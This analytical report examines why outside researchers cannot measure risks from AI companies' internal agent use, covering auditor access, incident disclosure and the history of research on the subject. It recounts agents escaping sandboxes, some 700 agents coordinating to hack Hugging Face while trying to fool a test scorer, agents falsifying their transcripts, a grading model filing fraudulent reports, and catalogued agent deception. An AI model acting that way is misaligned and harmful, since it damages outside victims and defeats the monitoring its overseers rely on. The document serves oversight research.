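Suppose a developer gives a researcher access for a few weeks and she gets a usable estimate. To check it, a second team would need the same model with the same tools and monitors. Outsiders rarely get even one such opportunity. Access is at the developer's discretion, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that test windows rarely open more than a few weeks before a release. By the time a second team has funding, the developer may have replaced the model.

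Companies also often decline to promise that they won't train on evaluators' test data. If a later team repeats a test and finds a lower rate of harmful action, the first team may have made a mistake, the agents may have improved, or the developer may have trained the model on the test questions. Without the training records, the later team can't tell which.

Developers have reasons for keeping access short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists leaks, the demands on staff, and the possibility that evaluators who work with several companies will carry know-how from one to another. It suggests measures such as accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to what the evaluator's role requires. These measures make access safer but take staff time to set up. A developer that has already done this for one team has little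 incentive to do it again so that another team can check the first team's results.

### Persuading reviewers, funders and officials

A journal reviewer could fairly object that a researcher's simulated office may not resemble any real company, and the developer holds the records needed to answer that objection. A funder might prefer a project likely to produce a narrower range than 0.00005 to 2,500. It is hard to know how often missing information leads to rejection, because rejected papers and grant applications are rarely public.

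Kwon and Casper point out that a legal power to demand information is useful only to officials who already know what to request and from whom. Their clearest example is a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But if a system never leaves the company, the department has no reason to ask about it. An outside study could provide a reason, but a researcher would need the same information to make the study convincing.

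In their paper on disclosure, Charnock and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't make informed recommendations until they understand how developers use models internally. This is slightly overstated, since outsiders can at least recommend disclosure, as the paper does. But this lack of understanding may explain why so much of the literature asks for more transparency and so little recommends, say, a particular ratio of human reviewers to agents.

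### What outsiders did instead

Researchers without access have mainly relied on tests of public models, simulated workplaces, company documents and interviews.

A researcher can give a public model thousands of tasks and count how often it does something harmful. Other teams can repeat the test while the model remains on sale. The result applies only to that model with its public safeguards. Models also increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Finding no harmful behaviour is therefore weak evidence that even the tested model is safe.

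In a simulated workplace, the researcher gives an agent a fictional job, with files, messages and tools, and arranges an opportunity to misbehave. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses 20 scenarios in 17 environments, designed so that a harmful action becomes possible partway through. Such experiments can show that a model will do something under certain conditions, and they let researchers compare models or safeguards fairly. But because the researcher creates the opportunities, the results can't show how often real agents encounter one. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of simulated cases and such cases make up one in 100,000 real runs, the real rate is one in 2 million, but only the company could check the one in 100,000 figure.

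Researchers can sometimes use company documents to derive a number that the company never published. Pistillo and colleagues, for example, calculated Anthropic's weekly number of transcripts from the number its monitors flag and the share of the total that this represents. The method depends on what the company chooses to publish, and it can't show whether staff follow the procedures described in the documents.

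In interviews, employees can describe the gap between written rules and daily practice. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell on-site evaluators things informally that they wouldn't say through formal channels, including concerns they haven't raised with management. An outside researcher who interviews staff by phone or over coffee may hear some of this too, but only from those willing to talk. Interviewees also can't report actions that nobody noticed, so interviews are a poor source for the number the researcher most wants.

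She could combine all four, taking the number of runs from documents, the permissions from interviews, the rate of harmful action from public models and the share missed from a simulated workplace. But the resulting estimate wouldn't describe any real company, because each number would come from a different setting. The assumption of independence would also be least plausible in this case.

### How much difference access makes

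Researchers were studying how access affects audits before internal use became a prominent concern. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguished three main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal activity, and lets the auditor retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. At the time, most voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models had been black-box.

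Casper and colleagues identified several weaknesses in black-box audits. No one can test every possible input to a model, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor can't examine a content filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without correcting the underlying fault. Outside-the-box access probably matters most for studying unnoticed harm, because permissions and monitors are part of the company's systems, not the model's weights.

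*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) took a more favourable view, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box audits are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access and provide evidence about the system itself. The two papers are compatible, because a minimum can still be insufficient. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also described black-box results as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice, which is harder to defend now that models can recognise tests. Outsiders often lack even black-box access to unreleased internal models.

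Access had improved little by January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation about training and deployment.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far more data or computing power can make up for an auditor's limited access. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varied what each could use, and compared the results on three tasks.

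One task was to estimate whether a model treats two groups differently. More queries helped considerably, while deeper access to the model helped little, which makes sense because this kind of unfairness is a difference between average outputs. In another task, the auditor had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only the final answers did no better than chance however many queries they made, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Auditors with access to all the model's layers averaged roughly 0.7.

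The last task was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internal layers scored 0.90. Those with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, and access to more layers barely improved the score.

These results suggest that if a developer refuses to share model internals, an auditor studying fairness can ask for more queries instead. Extra queries are a weaker substitute when the auditor is looking for concealment. Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

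The experiments are limited evidence about internal use because the fairness and manipulation tasks used small models built for the purpose, and all three tasks varied access to a model rather than to a company's logs or permission settings. Goyal and colleagues say their method could extend to logs and internal documents, which the academic in this example needs.

Deeper access also did not make auditors reliable on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Auditors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on kinds they had never encountered. More data sometimes lowered their scores on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they had learned the training examples too closely. If the same is true of harmful actions by internal agents, auditors will need real examples of those actions, and most of the known examples are in the developers' incident records.

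## What does the lack of incident data hide?

An incident is an event in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, whether or not harm follows. Developers, journalists and victims disclosed dozens of incidents in 2026, often months after they happened. Outsiders can learn from these cases what agents are capable of, but rarely how often agents act this way, because they don't know how many agents ran without trouble or how many incidents were never made public.

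### What a usable record contains

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is one of the fuller incident records available. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which it had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six hit the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents. Claude was meant to attack fictional companies inside a sealed environment. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor that helps run such tests, had left a connection open.

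The number of incidents depends on how a researcher defines one. In the four runs against the same company, the model Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on, although in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it decided that its target was real. A researcher studying how often tests go wrong would count all six runs, while one studying whether models knowingly attack outsiders might count four, or only two. Anthropic gave enough detail for readers to apply their own definition.

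Developers also have to decide which events to report. OpenAI knew about an incident involving a wiki, but the public learned of it from the press. OpenAI said in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the incident similar to cases it had already shared. It added that neither OpenAI nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training, testing and use.

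An incident record should include near misses as well as harms. On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a spreadsheet needed files from the internet, which it had no permission to use. It tried for a long time to escape its sandbox and failed. The attempt harmed nobody outside the company, so a list of harms would omit it. But by 26 May other agents had escaped, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Near misses are usually more common than disasters and happen earlier, so they are more useful for both statistics and warnings.

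The circumstances matter because the same act can have different causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone doesn't prove that a model is misaligned, because researchers have mostly found innocent explanations when they looked closely at worrying behaviour. To judge a case, researchers need to know which model was running, what instructions and tools it had, which safeguards were on and whether its task was possible. These details can also change how often models act harmfully. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems during one hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

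Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, collected 59 public AI incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause. Manifold stands to gain customers if disclosure looks poor, but anyone can check its count against the public documents.

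Finally, a record needs to include the total number of runs. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. The four runs against one company had the same cause, so it is safer to count them as one incident, which leaves three independent incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. With so few incidents, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. For most developers, an outsider could calculate only a far wider range.

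Even this total may be the wrong one for some purposes, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. If, to invent a number, only 1,000 of those runs had an open connection, then Claude attacked a real organisation in one of every 167 runs in which it easily could have. The rate across all the counted runs would help Anthropic plan its testing, while the rate across runs with an open connection would help someone predict what Claude might do on the open internet.

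Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public disclosure page by mid-October. Forlini does not give the number of runs behind those 19, so comparing them with Anthropic's three would not show which company had more incidents per run. Incidents also vary in scale. One may be a single agent spending money without permission, while another involves hundreds of agents over several days.

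### Why databases built from news reports miss internal events

Public databases can make up for what developers leave out only when journalists hear about an event. The AI Incident Database, for example, compiled its entry on the attack on Hugging Face from articles by Reuters, Wired, Transformer and others. Journalists have little chance of hearing about an event that stays inside a company.

News coverage also distorts the count of incidents that are recorded. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that classifies news stories about AI. It has at least three entries for the Hugging Face attack: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), both dated 28 July.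 The monitor puts Anthropic's three breaches into one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September. A researcher who counted these four entries would count OpenAI's one attack as three incidents and Anthropic's three breaches as one.

A researcher who charted the incidents by entry date would also get the timing wrong. The chart would show a burst of misbehaviour in late summer that partly reflects when companies published, although the Hugging Face attack began on 11 July and Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April. She would also learn little about scale. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but the OECD's summaries of it mention "models", "two" models and "a rogue AI agent".

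Some duplicates are harder to spot. Australian officials revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics portal without permission in June. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had bypassed the access controls of a government website, also in June, and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. These may be the same event. OpenAI didn't name the website and did not immediately answer when Forlini asked. Aviation investigators can match two reports of an accident by the aircraft and the flight number, but AI incidents have no such identifier.

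### How long the 2026 cases took to come out

The table covers seven cases from 2026 for which at least the month is known. Where only the month is known, the last column gives the shortest and longest possible interval.

| Event | Happened | Developer knew | Became public | Who revealed it | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 days for the earliest |
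| Unreleased OpenAI model posts private test results on GitHub, a code-sharing site | By about 11 May | No date given | 20 July | OpenAI | At least 70 days |
| Hacking incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May | No date given | September | The press; Google then confirmed it | 93–152 days |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | No date given | September | Australian officials | 63–115 days |
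| OpenAI model spends from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | Mid-October | OpenAI | About 110 days |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim | 5 days |
| OpenAI model that grades other models tries to file fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October | OpenAI | At most 10 days |

The Hugging Face attack became public fastest because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face published its account four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. But before Anthropic published, it reached two of the three organisations its models had breached, and neither had noticed anything. The Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took "way too long", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers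 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Most of the measurable delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find its earliest breach and six more to disclose it. OpenAI took between 67 and 96 days to find the cryptocurrency payment, then a few weeks to disclose it. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. By the end of the second day of the search, it had identified all three incidents in transcripts it had held for up to three months. In these cases, the companies had the evidence but had not examined it closely enough.

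Some delay after discovery is reasonable, because a company may need to warn victims or repair a flaw before attackers hear of it, and early accounts are often wrong. But in the cases above, a few days or weeks was enough. Outsiders don't know when the developers found out about the GitHub, Gemini and Australian cases, so they can't tell slow detection from slow disclosure.

IT Brew reports that Manifold found a median delay of 70 days between the first harmful action and disclosure. This probably understates how long incidents stay hidden, because Manifold can only measure the delay for incidents that somebody disclosed. If half of all incidents were disclosed after a median of 70 days and the other half never were, the published median would still be 70 days.

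Two events in the table had no obvious outside victim. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the GitHub posting, as Transformer notes, but at most ten days to disclose the grading model's fraudulent reports. In between, after the Hugging Face attack, it had set up the disclosure page and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations. So a company can disclose such events quickly if it decides to, but no outsider could have noticed if OpenAI had left either one out.

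For the same reason, a low number of disclosed incidents is poor evidence of safety. A developer that never reviews its transcripts, or never publishes what it finds, would add no incidents to the table and could look safer than OpenAI. It is also unclear why most of OpenAI's 19 incidents happened in May or June. Its agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched the records of those months more thoroughly after July.

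Testing by outside organisations is one partial solution. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute could report this because it had run the test, but it can't do the same for an agent at work inside Anthropic.

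Late discovery can also let a mistake recur. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by Irregular, a contractor. Irregular's chief executive blamed human error in setting up the isolation. If the same error caused the Anthropic and Google incidents, a prompt review in April might have prevented Google's in May.

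### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, but OpenAI didn't know this. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards of public products because it wanted to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

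*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They found that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. One agent came to coordinate much of the work and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

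The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. By the afternoon of 11 July, the search for clues about the scorer had turned into an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents. They recognised that this was outside their assignment, but they gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

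The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of the 1,200 that used the message board, an alarming share. They might be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.5% of all the agents launched, because "tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or nearly 100,000. Neither percentage measures how readily an agent would join if invited, because most of the agents launched apparently never found the board, and some that did may have finished before the attack began.

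OpenAI had three warnings before the attack, but it didn't link its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue.
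- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked its agents to the attack.

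The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't understand the importance of the message board in early July, although colleagues had seen agents using a message board six weeks earlier. So incident data was missing inside the company as well. With better records, staff might have connected the observation in May to the alert in June, two weeks before the attack.

In its first public account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said accurately that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but it did not mention these earlier warnings. They became public on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. For an outsider studying how well companies respond to alerts, the decision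 of 27 June is probably the most valuable fact in the case, and it became public 60 days after it was made.

The August reports also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI described models hunting for the test's solutions, and its technical report still described agents cheating by looking for them online. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would leave agents with the same reason to attack the scorer.

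OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that it never meant to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part. The internal model was partly trained while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet. It may therefore have learned in training to look for such a board, a possibility nobody could have guessed from the July account.

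Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI set the scope, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened in May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also draws attention to the short period covered.

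Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. In its earlier technical report, OpenAI had mentioned agents using other people's Hugging Face accounts that month and stated that it had no evidence of a connection to the July attack.

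### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

Before the attack, METR had assembled the most systematic public collection of agent incidents. It gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment published in May 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR included only incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, and left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

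METR graded each incident on two scales, defined in its *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it had no right to. Deceptiveness covers what it did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent showed some degree of both overreach and deceptiveness. In five, its deception could have fooled the user even on closer review.

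METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where the cases came from:

| Source | Incidents | How METR selected them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of developers' models | 18 | The most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating, after a quick review |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | All those an AI agent found that were described in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same |
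| Developers taking part in the assessment | 2 | Shared anonymously |

The catalogue is good evidence that agents from leading developers behave in these ways, often without anyone trying to provoke them. METR believes that most of the 24 cases from public documents happened in real use. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or to appear to have finished, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power.

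The way METR found the cases rules out most comparisons. Nearly half the catalogue comes from Anthropic's documents and none from Google's or Meta's, which reflects how much each company publishes. Thirteen cases involve Mythos Preview and one involves Opus 4.6, but these counts can't show which model misbehaves more often, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many tasks each model did or how closely the company watched them. The share of incidents involving deception can't be generalised either, since METR picked its own 18 cases for being interesting. Comparing severity is also complicated, because Opus 4.7 graded all the incidents, including seven of its own.

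Only two of the 44 cases came from developers' private reports to METR, even though the four companies gave it other confidential information for the assessment. METR writes that it can't rule out "much more severe incidents" that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

An agent that erased the evidence of what it did would be much less likely to appear in a catalogue of documented cases. This weakens one of METR's more reassuring findings. No agent in its catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. To estimate how often agents do erase evidence, METR would need another source of information, such as planted tests.

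The Hugging Face attack then provided a case similar to the one missing from the catalogue. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but researchers now have to ask whether a log is accurate as well as whether they can get it. In October, METR recommended that companies protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as strictly as critical security systems.

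### What METR thinks an investigation should answer

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, METR proposed that developers log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out the questions METR wants answered.

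To establish what happened in an incident, investigators should identify the models involved, the conditions, the active safeguards and how the agent's reasoning developed. They should also find out whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several agents colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the last question requires new experiments, because a transcript records only one set of circumstances.

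Other questions about the cause are whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the underlying problem or only this instance of it.

To answer these questions, METR thinks outside researchers need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would also retrain the models without parts of the training data to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be a natural choice to do this work, but the questions are reasonable whoever investigates.

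Searching the training data would also help with the missing totals. If investigators know how many training runs they searched and how many contained similar behaviour, they can calculate a rate. An investigation of a single dramatic event can't provide a rate, however detailed it is.

The August inquiry answered many of METR's questions about what happened, including how the agents reasoned and collaborated. It didn't cover the earlier incidents in training or the fixes OpenAI planned, so it is still largely up to OpenAI to answer questions about causes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argues that there is reason to believe training had rewarded successful cheating, since a scoring program that doesn't detect a cheat still rewards it. OpenAI disclosed a case that fits his explanation, in which an agent downloaded the hospital data without permission and the automated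 grader marked some of its responses correct. Independent researchers would need the training records to find out how often training rewarded such behaviour and whether that led to the attack.

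## Was secrecy the main reason the risk was studied late?

Without incident records, logs or permission lists, outsiders could not measure the risks of internal AI use. They could still have described those risks, but hardly anyone outside the developers wrote about them at length before 2025. When Stix and colleagues published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025, Apollo Research called it "the first report of its kind" and its subject a "critical blind spot".

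Secrecy is one possible reason for the delay. Another is that models could not yet work alone for long, so there was little to study. Developers and evaluators may have built their policies and tests around public release, or worried mainly about what the public would do with AI. Funders and journals may have rewarded other work. Each explanation would lead us to expect research at a different time and of a different kind.

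| Explanation | When research should appear | What kind of research |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders lacked facts | After developers disclose more or let outsiders in | Warnings and legal analysis at first; measurements only with a company's help |
| Models could not act alone for long | Once agents can do hours of work unaided | Early work about future models, then studies of real agents by insiders and outsiders at about the same time |
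| Policies and tests centred on public release | After critics attack that focus | Many tests of models about to go on sale, few of agents at work inside the company |
| Attention went to misuse by the public | After a shock or a campaign shifts attention | Passing mentions of internal use, low on lists of priorities |
| Funders and journals rewarded other work | After new money or new outlets appear | Blog posts and nonprofit reports long before journal articles |

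### Warnings before 2025

Writers on AI risk had already imagined a company that sets many copies of a model to work on research and loses control of them. In 2023, practical advice to developers began to cover this danger.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023) explains how developers could test models for dangerous abilities before training and releasing them. Its section on deployment is mostly about products and outside users, but it ends with one sentence on internal use, which suggests that even a coding assistant for the company's own AI researchers could need testing first, for instance for the ability to "insert subtle vulnerabilities into code". This is an early version of the worry about sabotaged training code, and anyone could have thought of it without seeing a company's private records.

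In the same weeks, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what developers should do, and 51 replied. One of the 50 statements they could rate was that developers should treat internal deployments, such as using models to write code, similarly to external ones, and assess the risks beforehand. Of the 36 people who rated it, 28 agreed, only ten of them strongly, and three disagreed. By comparison, 47 of 51 strongly agreed with the general statement that developers should assess risks before deploying models. The statement on internal use ranked 45th out of 50 by average agreement.

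The exact rank is uncertain with so few answers, and some respondents may have objected to treating the two kinds of deployment alike rather than to concern about internal use. Still, the survey is useful because it recorded experts' priorities before there was a body of research on the topic. They seem to have found the idea sensible but less pressing than most of the others.

The survey also gives a little evidence on whether experts felt they lacked the facts. Only one of the 36 people who responded to the statement on internal use answered "I don't know", compared with 13 of 51 for a statement about adopting a general risk management framework. Another 15 skipped the statement on internal use, which was optional, but about as many skipped each of the other optional statements. Secrecy evidently didn't stop experts from having an opinion, but it may have affected which opinion they had,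 since they couldn't see how developers were using their models.

Respondents could also suggest their own practices. One suggestion was that developers track and report how well their models can automate AI research. Chan and colleagues worked out a similar idea in detail almost three years later.

By September 2023, Anthropic's safety policy covered internal use. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable. The risks it listed included misuse by the company's own staff and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". For the next level of capability, it required controls on both internal and public use. A week later, METR (then called ARC Evals) recommended policies of this kind to all developers in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wrote that if a developer can't reliably prevent users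 from getting a model's help with biological weapons, for example, the developer should not deploy the model at all, "including internally".

These documents rule out the possibility that secrecy kept outsiders from even recognising the risk. They also show that at least one developer's policy covered more than public release. But nearly all of the warnings are about future models. Anthropic judged that Claude 2, its model at the time, did not yet appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The warnings are also brief, and they don't describe what any company's AI systems were then doing internally.

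### What researchers could write without access

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticized many safety policies, including OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, for concentrating on testing a model before the public could use it. Crash tests work well for cars because a car mainly endangers people once it is on the road, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone outside the company has used it, through theft, misuse by employees or goals its developer never intended.

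METR recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, improve their monitoring, disclose how they manage unreleased models, and protect whistleblowers better. It described these measures as "much more neglected" than testing before release.

METR's post relied on published safety policies, comparisons with other industries and reasoning about how each danger could arise. METR included its own earlier work among the tests it criticised for focusing on release, which makes the criticism more credible. The post contains no example of an agent misbehaving inside a company. Without access, METR could explain why a test before release would come too late to stop internal misuse, but it couldn't tell whether such misuse had happened or how likely it was at any particular company.

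Three months later, Stix and colleagues extended the argument to two long-term dangers. A misaligned system that does AI research might gradually escape its developer's control, or a small group might use internal systems to gain power without anyone outside noticing. Their report drew on public documents, which didn't show internal permissions or safeguards, so readers couldn't tell how close any company was to either danger.

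Acharya and Delaney gave more attention to theft in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They argued that unreleased models may be well ahead of public ones, which attracts foreign states and other attackers, and that companies' security was "likely insufficient" to stop the most capable attackers. They also thought future models might secretly run copies of themselves on company servers or corrupt the training of their successors. They recommended that the US government evaluate internal systems more widely and give developers intelligence about threats.

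*The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, drew on a surprising amount of public information. A hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and learned how the company designed its models. In July 2025, a US government employee had accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Google was generating over a quarter of its new code with AI and had an internal coding assistant trained on its private data. Researchers had also shown in experiments that they could train a model to pass safety tests and then misbehave when it encountered a specific trigger.

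This is reasonable evidence that companies can lose valuable secrets and that models can hide bad behaviour, but weaker evidence about current defences. The think tank RAND had defined five levels of security for AI companies, from stopping hobby hackers to withstanding the world's most capable attackers. Acharya and Delaney wrote that it was "impossible to say exactly" which level each company had reached. Their best evidence was Google's own statement that Gemini 2.5 was aligned with the second level. Estimating the likelihood of a theft would have required at least an inspection of the companies' defences and a record of attempted break-ins.

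In January 2026, Kwon and Casper asked whether the newest AI laws covered internal use. They argued that the laws had gaps because legislators had borrowed from product regulation the assumption that danger begins when a product reaches the market. They relied on legal texts and executives' public statements. For instance, Amodei had said that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's code, and Elon Musk had said that Grok, his company's model, would read every post and watch every video to match users with content.

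Secrecy hardly limited this part of the research, because anyone can read a law and find what it omits. But it did limit what Kwon and Casper could say about the consequences. They could not establish which systems the laws did not cover, what those systems could do or whether staff followed the company's safety rules. A gap that leaves out a few harmless tools matters much less than one that leaves out an agent with control over training.

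Other researchers took up the subject fairly quickly. By December 2025, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) had examined it under European law. That month, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cited the Apollo and IAPS reports for the claim that models can do harm before release.

Some writers compared AI agents with disloyal employees. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and notes that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* lists blackmail, sabotage and self-copying among the behaviours that researchers have observed in AI models. These observations come from research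 settings, so the memo's claims about what the same acts would amount to in real use are inferences. Security specialists can probably adapt many of their methods for handling human insiders, but they can't learn from the comparison how often an AI agent betrays its developer's trust.

### How well the other explanations fit

The weakness of earlier models explains the timing well. In their August 2025 essay, Acharya and Delaney cite METR's estimate that GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take a skilled person around two hours, and add that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. Projecting the trend backwards gives about one hour in January 2025 and less than ten minutes in May 2023. An agent that fails half of its ten-minute tasks is unlikely to sabotage a research programme unnoticed. A researcher in 2023 could sensibly have decided that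 other risks were more urgent, and the burst of writing in 2025 came when agents were starting to do more substantial work.

This explanation works less well for theft and misuse by employees, since a thief or a disloyal engineer can supply the skills that the model lacks. It also doesn't explain why research in 2025 contained so few measurements. By August, agents could do tasks worth studying, but Acharya and Delaney still had to rely on laboratory experiments and press reports.

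METR's January 2025 post supports the view that tests and policies centred on release. But Anthropic's policy had covered internal use since 2023, and outsiders still learned little about how the company's staff used Claude, so including internal use in a policy evidently doesn't produce research on it. Secrecy also partly caused the focus on release. Evaluators often tested near-final models because those were the ones companies let them test.

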